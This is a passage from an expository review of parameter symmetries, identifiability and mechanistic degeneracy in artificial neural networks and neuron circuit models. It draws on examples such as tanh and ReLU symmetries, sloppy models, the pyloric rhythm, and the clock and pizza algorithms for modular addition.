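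All these symmetries arise in the same way. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, derive the one for reordering in a single line:

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

Here σ applies the activation function (such as tanh or ReLU) to each unit, and P is a matrix that reorders the units. The first step works because reordering before σ has the same effect as reordering after it, so the next layer can undo the change. With purely linear units, any invertible matrix would work in place of P. The tanh nonlinearity restricts the choice to matrices that reorder units or flip their signs, or do both.

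These symmetries make it misleading to compare two networks weight by weight. Averaging the tanh network above with a copy with both units' signs flipped would set every weight to zero, although the two compute the same function. Lim and colleagues built networks with fewer symmetries by fixing some weights at random values, in a different pattern for each unit. Averaging two of these networks, trained separately, gave better performance than averaging two standard networks, even after an algorithm had matched up the standard networks' units. This suggests that symmetries account for part of the apparent difference between separately trained networks.

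### Attention heads

An attention head in a transformer controls how strongly each position in the input draws on every other. It uses weight matrices W_Q and W_K to turn the activity at one position into a query vector q and the activity at another into a key vector k. The head then multiplies matching entries of q and k and adds the products to get a score. The two vectors affect the output only through this score.

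Zhao and colleagues explain in their survey that an attention head's scores stay the same if its query matrix W_Q is replaced with W_Q·g⁻¹ and its key matrix W_K with W_K·gᵀ, for any invertible matrix g. Suppose q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), which gives a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If g has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new vectors are q = (1, 1) and k = (4, 1), and the score is 4 + 1 = 5. With 64 entries per query, a head has 64² = 4,096 independent directions in which its weights can change without changing its scores. The head's value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way without affecting its output, and reordering the heads also leaves the model's outputs the same.

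A single entry of a query or key therefore has little meaning by itself. Removing the first entry from both vectors leaves a score of 2 in the original version and 1 in the new one. The product W_Q·W_Kᵀ is the same in both versions, so it is safer to study than either matrix alone.

### Linear systems with hidden states

Linear recurrent networks have the same freedom in their hidden state. Such a network follows two equations:

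x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), y(t) = C·x(t).

Here x is the hidden state, u the input and y the output. Let T be any invertible matrix, and describe the state by Tx instead of x. Multiplying the first equation by T shows that the new description obeys equations of the same form, with matrices

(TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹).

The two systems respond identically to every input if both start from rest. A brief input produces the output CAᵏB after k further steps, and the T's cancel in that product.

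Two pairs of units from the first section illustrate this. In the unconnected pair, one unit keeps 0.9 of its activity at each step and the other keeps 0.5. The input reaches both units with a weight of 1, and the output is the sum of their activities. A matrix T with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) transforms this pair into the connected pair, in which each unit keeps 0.7 of its activity and receives 0.2 of its partner's. The input now reaches only the first unit, with a weight of 2, and the output is that unit's activity.

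| Output after a single input pulse | Unconnected pair | Connected pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both units present | 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 | 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 |
| Second unit removed | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 2, 1.4, 0.98, 0.686 |

Any such change preserves the eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.5, but can alter the connections between the units. With T = [1, 1; 0, 1], the second unit inhibits the first with a weight of −0.4 and receives no input from it. Two units with no connections, mutual excitation or one-way inhibition can therefore produce the same outputs.

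A change of coordinates preserves eigenvalues, so it cannot turn a feedforward chain into a line attractor. The false attractors that Qian and colleagues found must therefore have another source. A change of coordinates can, however, make a normal network non-normal, as it does when it turns the unconnected pair into its equivalent with a one-way connection.

The eigenvalues are identifiable only if no state is redundant, meaning that the input can reach every direction of the hidden state and every direction affects the output. Control theorists call such a system minimal, and exactly one T connects any two minimal systems with the same input-output behaviour. A unit that receives input but has no path to the output is redundant, and its eigenvalue could be 0.1 or 0.99 without changing the output. Two units that both keep 0.9 of their activity and receive the same input are also redundant,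 because their activities are always equal and a single unit could replace them.

Nonlinear units remove this freedom as well. Albertini and Sontag (1993) proved in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* that input-output measurements determine the weights of nonlinear feedback networks under weak conditions, apart from symmetries such as reordering the units. The theorem assumes that all units share the same activation function. A model can reveal the wiring from inputs and outputs alone only if it is nonlinear and has the right activation function, which is a demanding requirement for a model of real neurons.

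### Relabelling and redundancy

Two equivalent settings differ only in how they label the parts if every experiment on one network has a counterpart on the other with the same result. Reordering the units meets this condition, since removing the first unit of one network corresponds to removing, say, the third unit of the other. Rescaling also meets it, as long as the experimenter converts the values. Setting a unit to 1 in one network may correspond to setting it to 5 in the other, much as 0 °C corresponds to 32 °F.

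An attention head with changed query and key matrices matches the original only if the experimenter treats the head as a single part. Likewise, the connected and unconnected pairs match only if the experimenter may act on combinations of units, because removing one unit affects the two pairs differently.

Duplicate units fail the test in a more serious way. Suppose two hidden units receive exactly the same input and so always have the same activity h. With output weights a₁ and a₂, the network computes (a₁ + a₂)·h, and the data can determine only the sum. If the sum is 5, all the following settings give the same function:

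| Output weights | Both units present | First unit removed | Second unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5h | 0 | 5h |
| (2, 3) | 5h | 3h | 2h |
| (105, −100) | 5h | −100h | 105h |

Removing the first unit eliminates the output in the first network, cuts it by 40% in the second, and reverses its sign and makes it 20 times as large in the third. Depending on the network, an experimenter would conclude that the first unit produces all of the output, produces part of it, or counteracts a strong opposing contribution. Each conclusion would be correct only for the network the experimenter tested.

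No relabeling or rescaling turns (5, 0) into (2, 3). If one of these networks is the teacher and the other is the student, a perfect fit doesn't show what would happen if the teacher lost a unit. A preference for small weights would select (2.5, 2.5), but nothing in the data supports that choice over the others.

### When the outputs determine a tanh network

Mathematicians have asked since the early 1990s when a network's input-output function determines its architecture, weights and biases. The function can determine them only up to symmetries. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) point out in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* that the theorems also need conditions that rule out special cases.

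In the best-known early result, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the weights of a tanh network with one hidden layer are unique up to reordering and sign flips if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. That condition rules out units with no effect on the output, units whose activity never changes, and pairs of units whose activities are always equal or opposite.

Charles Fefferman extended the result to any number of layers in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). A perfect record of the outputs for all inputs then determines even the number of layers and the number of units in each. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), state a set of sufficient conditions:

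- No bias is zero, and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value.
- No weight is zero.
- For any two units in a layer that receive input from the same unit, the ratio of their two weights is not a fraction with a small denominator, where the layer's width sets the limit for "small".

Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions with probability 1. Fefferman and Markel note that their conditions exclude networks with duplicate units. The conditions are stronger than necessary, so a network that violates one, for instance by lacking a connection, may still be identifiable.

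The theorems have limited practical use because they require exactly equal outputs. Two nearly identical units, with biases of 1 and 1.001, can meet every condition, but only extremely accurate measurements would distinguish output weights of (5, 0) from (2, 3). *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) cites an extreme case in which a sequence of networks has outputs that approach zero, while every set of weights that produces those outputs grows without limit. Such sequences exist for any commonly used activation function when the first hidden layer has at least three units. Networks with nearly equal outputs can therefore have very different weights.

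### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at folds. Each fold lies where some unit switches on or off, so the folds reveal the units. With one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries unless some units share a fold or never switch. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, classified the exceptions. For example, the folds of two units cancel in

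ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) = x − 1.

Moving both folds to 2 and adding 1 to the output gives the same straight line, so the position of the shared fold is arbitrary.

With more layers, a later unit can hide an earlier unit's fold even when no units cancel. Consider a chain of two units, h = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(h − 1). Only v reaches the output, and it equals ReLU(x − 1). Now raise the first unit's bias by 2 and lower the second's by 2:

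h = ReLU(x + 2), v = ReLU(h − 3).

At x = 3, the first unit's activity is 3 in the original and 5 in the new version, but v is 2 in both. At x = −1, the first unit is inactive in the original and active in the new version, but v is 0 in both. The first unit is active for inputs above 0 in the original and above −2 in the new version, a difference that reordering and rescaling cannot explain.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe this symmetry for larger networks. They then give a complete answer for networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. Apart from a negligible set of special weights, such a network is non-identifiable exactly when at least one of these holds:

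- A unit in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never becomes active.
- A unit in the second hidden layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is never silent and acts linearly.
- One unit in the first hidden layer excites every unit in the second, while all the other weights between the two layers and all the second layer's biases are negative.

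These conditions depend only on signs, so anyone with the weights can check them easily. Settings that meet them become rare as layers widen. For networks with two units in each hidden layer, Gegenfurtner and colleagues bound the identifiable share of all settings between about 38% and 77%. With ten units, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5%.

Deeper networks are more often redundant. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several ways this happens. In one, two units in neighbouring layers are never active at the same time. Let h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and v = ReLU(h₂ − w·h₁). When x is positive, v is zero for any w ≥ 0. When x is negative, h₁ is zero, so w has no effect. An inhibitory connection of strength 100 therefore gives the same outputs as no connection, so the outputs don't determine even whether h₁ and v are connected.

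Even when no unit can be removed from a ReLU network without changing its function, the weights may still be free to change in ways beyond reordering and rescaling units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) constructs networks with this property. Their last hidden layer contains two units that are active for every input and therefore act linearly. Replacing these units with suitable mixtures of the two, and adjusting the output weights to compensate, leaves the function unchanged. By contrast, if a tanh network with one hidden layer has no smaller equivalent, its weights are unique up to reordering units and flipping signs.

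Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem shows that for every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, some region of parameter space contains only identifiable networks. The "most" in their title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not establish how large the region is or whether training reaches it.

A network's hidden symmetries also depend on its parameter values. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that within a broad class of smooth transformations, only reordering, rescaling and combinations of the two preserve the function at every setting of the weights. Shifting the biases as in the chain above preserves that chain's function but would change the function of most other networks.

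By contrast, *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) provides a complete set of symmetries for ReLU networks. It notes that these networks have symmetries that span three or more layers, whereas all redundancy in tanh networks comes from the single identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t).

Nobody can test a network on every input. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions under which a ReLU network's outputs on part of the input space determine its weights, up to reordering and rescaling. Under those conditions, two networks that agree on the tested part agree everywhere. The guarantee requires exact agreement and a tested region that contains enough of the folds. A unit has no fold in the region if it never switches there.

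### Functional dimension

A network's function can vary in fewer independent ways than the network has weights. The **functional dimension** at a given parameter setting is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can change the function. It is calculated from the Jacobian, a matrix that records how the output at each of many inputs responds to a small change in each parameter. The functional dimension is the highest rank this matrix can reach for any choice of inputs. For example, the model y = a·b·x has two parameters, but its functional dimension is 1 wherever a and b are not both zero, because the output depends on a and b only through their product.

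*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) gives a slightly larger example, a network with two hidden units and seven parameters:

y = ReLU(ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1).

The network's graph has three straight pieces: 5 − x up to x = 2.5, then x up to x = 4, then 2x − 4. The positions of the two folds and the overall height can vary independently, which gives three dimensions. The slopes add only two more, because the middle slope must be the sum of the outer ones (−1 + 2 = 1). The functional dimension is therefore 5. The other two dimensions of parameter space come from rescaling each of the two hidden units.

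In general, the functional dimension of a ReLU network cannot exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture their theorem covers reaches this limit for some parameter settings. Deng and colleagues count the distinct functions a network with bounded weights can represent, treating functions as distinct if they differ by more than a chosen tolerance. They find that the same number determines how fast this count grows as the tolerance shrinks. In the seven-parameter example, halving the tolerance multiplies the count by about 2⁵ = 32, compared with 2⁷ = 128 if all seven parameters affected the function independently.

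Individual networks often fall below the limit. Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of 5,000 random settings for each of several architectures, with as many inputs as units per layer:

| Units per layer | At the limit with three hidden layers | At the limit with five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The rest appear to have continuous hidden symmetries, but some may not, because the method can underestimate the dimension. With the number of inputs fixed at five, widening the layers no longer raised the share of settings without hidden symmetries. All these networks were small and untrained, so the percentages do not carry over to large trained models. The results do show that an architecture can have an identifiable region even when most random settings lie outside it.

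The Jacobian has one row for each recorded output value, so its rank is at most the number of recorded values. If a network has a million weights and 10,000 recorded values, there are at least 990,000 independent directions in which a small change to the weights leaves the fit unchanged, to a first approximation. Such a network is over-parameterised, meaning it has more adjustable weights than the task or data can determine. Most of these directions are not symmetries, because moving along them changes the outputs for inputs outside the data.

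### Sloppy models

Many parameter changes have some effect on the output, but one too small to measure. Near the best fit, the fitting error grows approximately as

½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + …).

Each δ is the distance moved in one direction of parameter space, and each λ is the curvature of the error in that direction. The curvature along a continuous symmetry is exactly zero. If the curvature in one direction is a million times smaller than in another, the parameters can move 1,000 times as far in the first direction for the same loss of fit.

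In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of biological systems. In all of them, the curvatures were spread roughly evenly over many orders of magnitude, so there was no clear gap between parameter combinations that matter and those that don't. The almost free directions also tended to involve several parameters at once. Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models sloppy.

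Sloppiness makes measuring each parameter separately an inefficient way to improve predictions, as the review *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) also points out. In the model y = a·b·x, suppose that recordings of y determine the product ab to within 1%, while a and b could each be wrong by a factor of ten. The model still predicts y to within 1%. If an experimenter instead measured a and b separately, each with an independent error of 10%, the model would predict y only to within about 14%.

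The data matter as much as the model. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that experiments designed to isolate and measure each parameter would not produce sloppy results. Suppose that two chemicals start at the same concentration and decay at rates a and b, and an instrument records only the total:

y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt).

Raising both rates from 1 to 1.1 changes the total by up to 0.07. Changing them to 0.9 and 1.1 changes it by at most about 0.005, because the slower decay of one chemical almost offsets the faster decay of the other. Without the second chemical, there is no such offset, and lowering a from 1 to 0.9 changes the remaining signal by up to 0.039, about seven times the largest change in the total with rates of 0.9 and 1.1.

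## Do networks trained on the same task work the same way inside?

The symmetries in the previous section connect networks that give exactly the same outputs on every input. Networks trained separately on the same task all do it well, but their outputs can still differ. Each starts from different random weights and may end up with a different mechanism. Some researchers have found nearly the same mechanism in thousands of networks, while others have found several mechanisms in networks that differ only in their starting weights. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers often compare different things, such as weights, dynamics or algorithms.

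### One rhythm from many circuits

The same question arises for animals. In lobsters and crabs, a small cluster of neurons controls the stomach. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker group, a neuron called LP, and a group called PY fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely the circuit's parameters must be set to produce this rhythm.

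Their simplified model had one neuron for each group and seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four synapses could each have one of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could each have one of six. The researchers simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations.

| Test | Circuits that passed | Share |
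|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 timing features within two standard deviations of the average in 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed the stricter test included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses still covered their full range of strengths. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in half of all simulated circuits but in only 0.1% of the successful ones. This synapse is also weak in real animals. Prinz and colleagues then selected circuits whose 15 features all lay within 10% of those of a chosen example. Most synapses still varied over their full range, but the speed of the rhythm restricted which pacemakers could produce it.

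A lot can therefore be inferred from the rhythm about one synapse and the pacemaker, but little about any other parameter taken alone. The other parameters still have to fit together, since about 98% of the combinations failed. So do a and b in the equation ab = 6 from the first section. Averaging the solutions (1, 6) and (6, 1) gives a = b = 3.5 and a product of 12.25. Similarly, averaging measurements from several animals could give a circuit that doesn't work.

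*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result in a different model of the rhythm. Even among circuits with similar timing, seven of 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of their allowed range.

These simulations probably overstate how much the parameters can vary in a living animal, because they tested each circuit under only one condition. Prinz and colleagues note that real circuits must also work when chemicals in the nervous system alter their neurons and synapses, which could rule out more parameter combinations. Disturbing a circuit can also reveal differences that don't show in its normal rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into neurons, which can shift the timing of a rhythm in ways that reveal the connection weights.

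### Measuring the differences between trained networks

Prinz and colleagues chose their parameters from a grid. Training might favour a much narrower set of solutions. To measure how much trained networks vary, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks with tanh units on four tasks:

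- In the flip-flop task, the network remembers the last nonzero input on each of several channels.
- In delayed discrimination, it receives two pulses separated by a delay and reports which was larger.
- In sine wave generation, it produces a wave at a requested frequency.
- In path integration, it tracks a position from a series of directions and speeds.

For each task and setting, researchers trained 50 networks from different random weights until the error had almost stopped falling. They then compared the networks' behaviour, dynamics and weights.

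To compare behaviour, they doubled the delay in the discrimination task and the trial length in the other tasks, then measured each network's error and calculated the standard deviation across networks. This measure can miss some differences, because two networks can make different mistakes of the same average size.

To compare dynamics, they fitted a matrix A to each network's activity, which predicts the next state from the current one. The difference between networks x and y is

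d = min ‖A_x − C·A_y·C⁻¹‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Networks therefore count as the same if their activity follows the same course in rotated coordinates.

The difference in weights is

d = min ‖W₁ − Pᵀ·W₂·P‖,

where W₁ and W₂ are the recurrent weights of the two networks and P can be any reordering of the units.

These measures give different results for the unconnected and connected pairs of linear units from the first section. The networks are linear and have no input, so A is the weight matrix. A 45° rotation turns one matrix into the other, so the difference in dynamics is 0, but the difference in weights is 0.4 because no reordering of the units makes the matrices match.

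Huang and colleagues changed four aspects of training and found these effects:

| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Wider network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty on complex weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

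The researchers made the tasks harder by adding channels. They also changed delayed discrimination in two ways, by lengthening the delay and by requiring networks to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. In each case, the networks' dynamics became more alike and their weights less alike. This fits Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. For example, a flip-flop network with one channel needs two stable states, while one with three channels needs eight, arranged so that each input changes only one of the three stored values.

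The weights probably diverge because many sets of weights can produce the required dynamics. Huang and colleagues found that training on harder tasks moved the weights further from their random starting values, so networks with different starting weights also ended up further apart.

**Feature learning** is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity. When it is weak, a network mostly reuses the random patterns it started with, which differ from network to network. Strong feature learning replaces them with patterns suited to the task, so the networks' dynamics become more alike. Strong feature learning also made the networks' errors on longer trials larger and more varied, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Networks with similar dynamics during training can therefore still behave differently in new conditions.

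Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, which would make dynamics less alike. But when the weights and learning rates were scaled to keep feature learning constant, wider networks were more alike in every respect.

**Penalties.** One penalty favoured recurrent weights of low rank, and the other pushed individual weights towards zero. Both made the networks more alike.

The results for weights are harder to interpret than those for dynamics. Doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them, so larger weights could explain part of the increase in distance on harder tasks, and smaller weights could explain part of the decrease under penalties. The measure also doesn't account for sign flips, which change a tanh network's weights but not its outputs. Two units that excite each other with weights of 0.5 can be equivalent to two that inhibit each other with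 weights of −0.5, but the distance between them is 1.4.

These methods can help researchers find a typical solution to study, but agreement between trained networks does not show that a brain uses the same solution. A penalty on high rank makes networks agree by imposing the same assumption on all of them. If the brain circuit violates that assumption, the networks could all be wrong in the same way, much as different fitting methods produced false attractors in Qian and colleagues' simulations.

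### Shared fixed points

The best-known evidence that trained networks converge comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues' *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks per task, using 30 random starts for each of the 96 combinations of four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

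In a flip-flop task with three channels, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of stored values, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed activity from one corner to another when an input arrived. The researchers drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with arrows showing the probability of moving from one to another. These graphs were very similar across architectures.

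The researchers also compared the geometry of the networks' activity by finding linear combinations of units that correlate between two networks. By this measure, the networks looked much less alike, and they clustered by architecture and activation function. In one test, trained networks were more similar to untrained ones than to trained networks with a different activation function. A high score on this measure therefore does not show that two networks solve a task the same way.

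When networks were trained to add up one of two noisy inputs, all the architectures formed an approximate line attractor. But the simplest architecture stored the total in a single pattern with an eigenvalue near 1, while the more complex ones spread it over many such patterns. The arrangement of fixed points along the line also varied with the activation function.

The evidence for convergence has a gap, because the method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points. In the flip-flop task, the researchers discarded the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10% of the total. These were the networks most likely to have a different mechanism. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, summarises the findings as convergence to "dynamically equivalent solutions", which is a stronger claim than the results support.

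Other studies have found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical training settings developed qualitatively different solutions, though the networks fell into a handful of classes. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks that learned to switch between rhythms differed in structure from one training run to the next, but in most runs the units behind the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the rest.

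Training may also miss some of the possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to look for them. The researchers trained networks one after another and penalised each new one if a linear formula could relate its activity to that of earlier networks. On several classic neuroscience tasks, the new networks stored information in patterns that kept changing over time, without relying on fixed points. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions.

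So the tasks do not require the fixed points that ordinary training tends to produce. A brain develops under different pressures, such as the need to save energy or use the same neurons for many tasks, and it might arrive at a solution that ordinary training misses.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have studied modular addition in more detail than almost any other task for small networks. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer did this with remainders after division by 113. Its method later became known as the **clock** algorithm. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, it works as follows:

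1. Place each number on a circle, with 30° between neighbours. The number 10 goes to 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 goes to 90°, at (0, 1).
2. Add the angles with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B. The result is (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that point. The answer 1 lies at 30° and scores 1, while 0 and 2 score 0.87.

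The real network used five circles with different spacings. Removing the corresponding frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing almost all the others slightly improved it. This is good evidence that the network relied on these circles.

The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers in which attention was constant, so this route was closed. They concluded that these networks used another method, which they called the **pizza** algorithm. For the same sum, a simple version has these steps:

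1. Place 10 and 3 on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle, 0.26 from the centre and in the direction of 15°. The midpoint always points to half the sum of the angles or to exactly the opposite side.
3. Double the direction. Both 15° and its opposite, 195°, become 30°. ReLU units can do this approximately using absolute values, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The new horizontal coordinate is |0.25| − |0.07| ≈ 0.18. A similar formula gives a vertical coordinate of about 0.09, so the new direction is about 27°.
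4. Score each answer by how far this point extends in the answer's direction. The answer 1 gets 0.21, compared with 0.18 for 0 and 0.17 for 2.

The pizza algorithm gives the right answer here by a much smaller margin. Its scores shrink as the two inputs move apart on the circle, and it fails when they are opposite each other. In both 10 + 4 = 2 and 9 + 3 = 0, the midpoint of the inputs is the centre of the circle, so the network cannot distinguish the two sums. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. In a pizza network trained on addition modulo 59, one circle gave 33% accuracy and three together gave 91%.

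Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. They also built transformers whose attention ranged in strength from constant to normal. As attention became stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. All these networks were perfectly accurate on test data, so measuring accuracy could not have revealed the switch.

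### One algorithm or two?

Later work has challenged the conclusion that these networks use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem breaks a sum into smaller ones. For example, because 91 = 7 × 13, one can find 50 + 51 modulo 91 by doing the addition modulo 7 and modulo 13. The results are 3 and 10, and the only number from 0 to 90 with both remainders is 10.

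Networks do something similar with softer constraints. Each circle gives high scores to the correct answer and some wrong ones, but when the scores from several circles are added, the correct answer has the highest total. The pizza network above used frequencies 3, 17 and 44, so neighbouring numbers are 3/59, 17/59 or 44/59 of a full turn apart. With frequency 17, an answer that is wrong by 7 scores 0.99, while the correct answer scores 1. With frequencies 3 and 44, the wrong answer scores −0.62 and 0.19. Its total is 0.56, compared with 3 for the correct answer (ignoring the pizza's weaker scores for distant inputs).

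McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this growth in clock transformers, pizza transformers and simpler feedforward networks. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (a learned list of numbers for each input) were the exception. They used every available frequency, and the researchers do not know why.

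The proposed algorithm is very general, because McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer ReLU unit whose input is the right kind of wave will fit their description. The substantial finding is therefore that trained networks use such waves and need only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also accept that clock and pizza circuits could compute the waves in very different ways, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

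Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the circuits themselves are nearly the same. In their account, the input to a unit in the first hidden layer after attention is

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If φ = ψ, this equals

cos φ·(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ·(sin θ_a + sin θ_b).

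The unit then depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the quantity the pizza algorithm uses. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal in both "clock" and "pizza" transformers. The researchers also analysed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the two algorithms. In both, over 99% of the variation in a group of units with the same frequency lay in two dimensions and formed a filled disc, as expected under the pizza algorithm. The researchers conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally.

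This is strong evidence against a clean division into clocks and pizzas, but the two example networks do differ. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than the distance between the inputs. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. A shared disc in the first hidden layer does not by itself explain this difference.

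It is also unclear how many networks fit either description. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for circles, as did about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Failing the test does not prove that a network uses another algorithm, since any network that mixes several frequencies in one component can fail it.

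### How the level of comparison changes the answer

One of the architectures that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied looks different inside. It receives the two numbers' embeddings side by side, while the simplest of the other networks adds them first. The side-by-side network's units have unequal shifts, so its first hidden layer keeps both angles, and the layer's activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers still count this as the same mechanism, because flattening the torus in a particular way produces the disc.

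An experiment could tell the two networks apart. It would again use the sums 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, and copy the activity of the units for the circle with 30° between neighbours from one sum to the other. In the disc network, these units receive the same input for both sums, so copying their activity changes nothing. In the torus network, their activity differs, and copying it would shift the scores towards the other sum's answer. The two networks share an algorithm in McCracken and colleagues' sense, but predicting the effect of this change requires knowing which network is being tested.

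Networks can also look more different than they are because of how researchers describe them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition by using discrete logarithms, which give the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce each input. Their algorithm had seemed messier than the one for addition only because the usual analysis made them appear to use every frequency.

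For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁵, or 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers ordered the numbers by these exponents instead of by size, only a few frequencies remained, and the units fell into clear groups, as they do in networks trained on addition.

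## Does accurate prediction show that the true mechanism was found?

Accuracy could not show when the transformers switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock. Researchers who model a brain often have little evidence besides accuracy, and they tend to treat the most predictive model as the best account of the mechanism. Several groups have tried this approach on systems whose mechanism they already knew. Their models often predicted well with the wrong dynamics or physical law, and good scores sometimes suggested the wrong architecture. Some kinds of prediction exposed these errors much better than others.

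### A neuron with hidden gates

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, used a famous model of a single neuron. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built it from experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The voltage V across the neuron's membrane changes as charged particles flow through channels:

C·dV/dt = I − g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L).

C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current the experimenter applies. The other three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops.

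The variables m, h and n are gates that range from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). Hodgkin and Huxley could not observe them and inferred them from the currents. Each gate x follows the same kind of rule:

dx/dt = (x_∞(V) − x)/τ_x(V).

The gate moves towards a voltage-dependent target x_∞ with time constant τ_x. The m gate is the fastest, with a time constant of at most about half a millisecond in the study's voltage-clamp tests.

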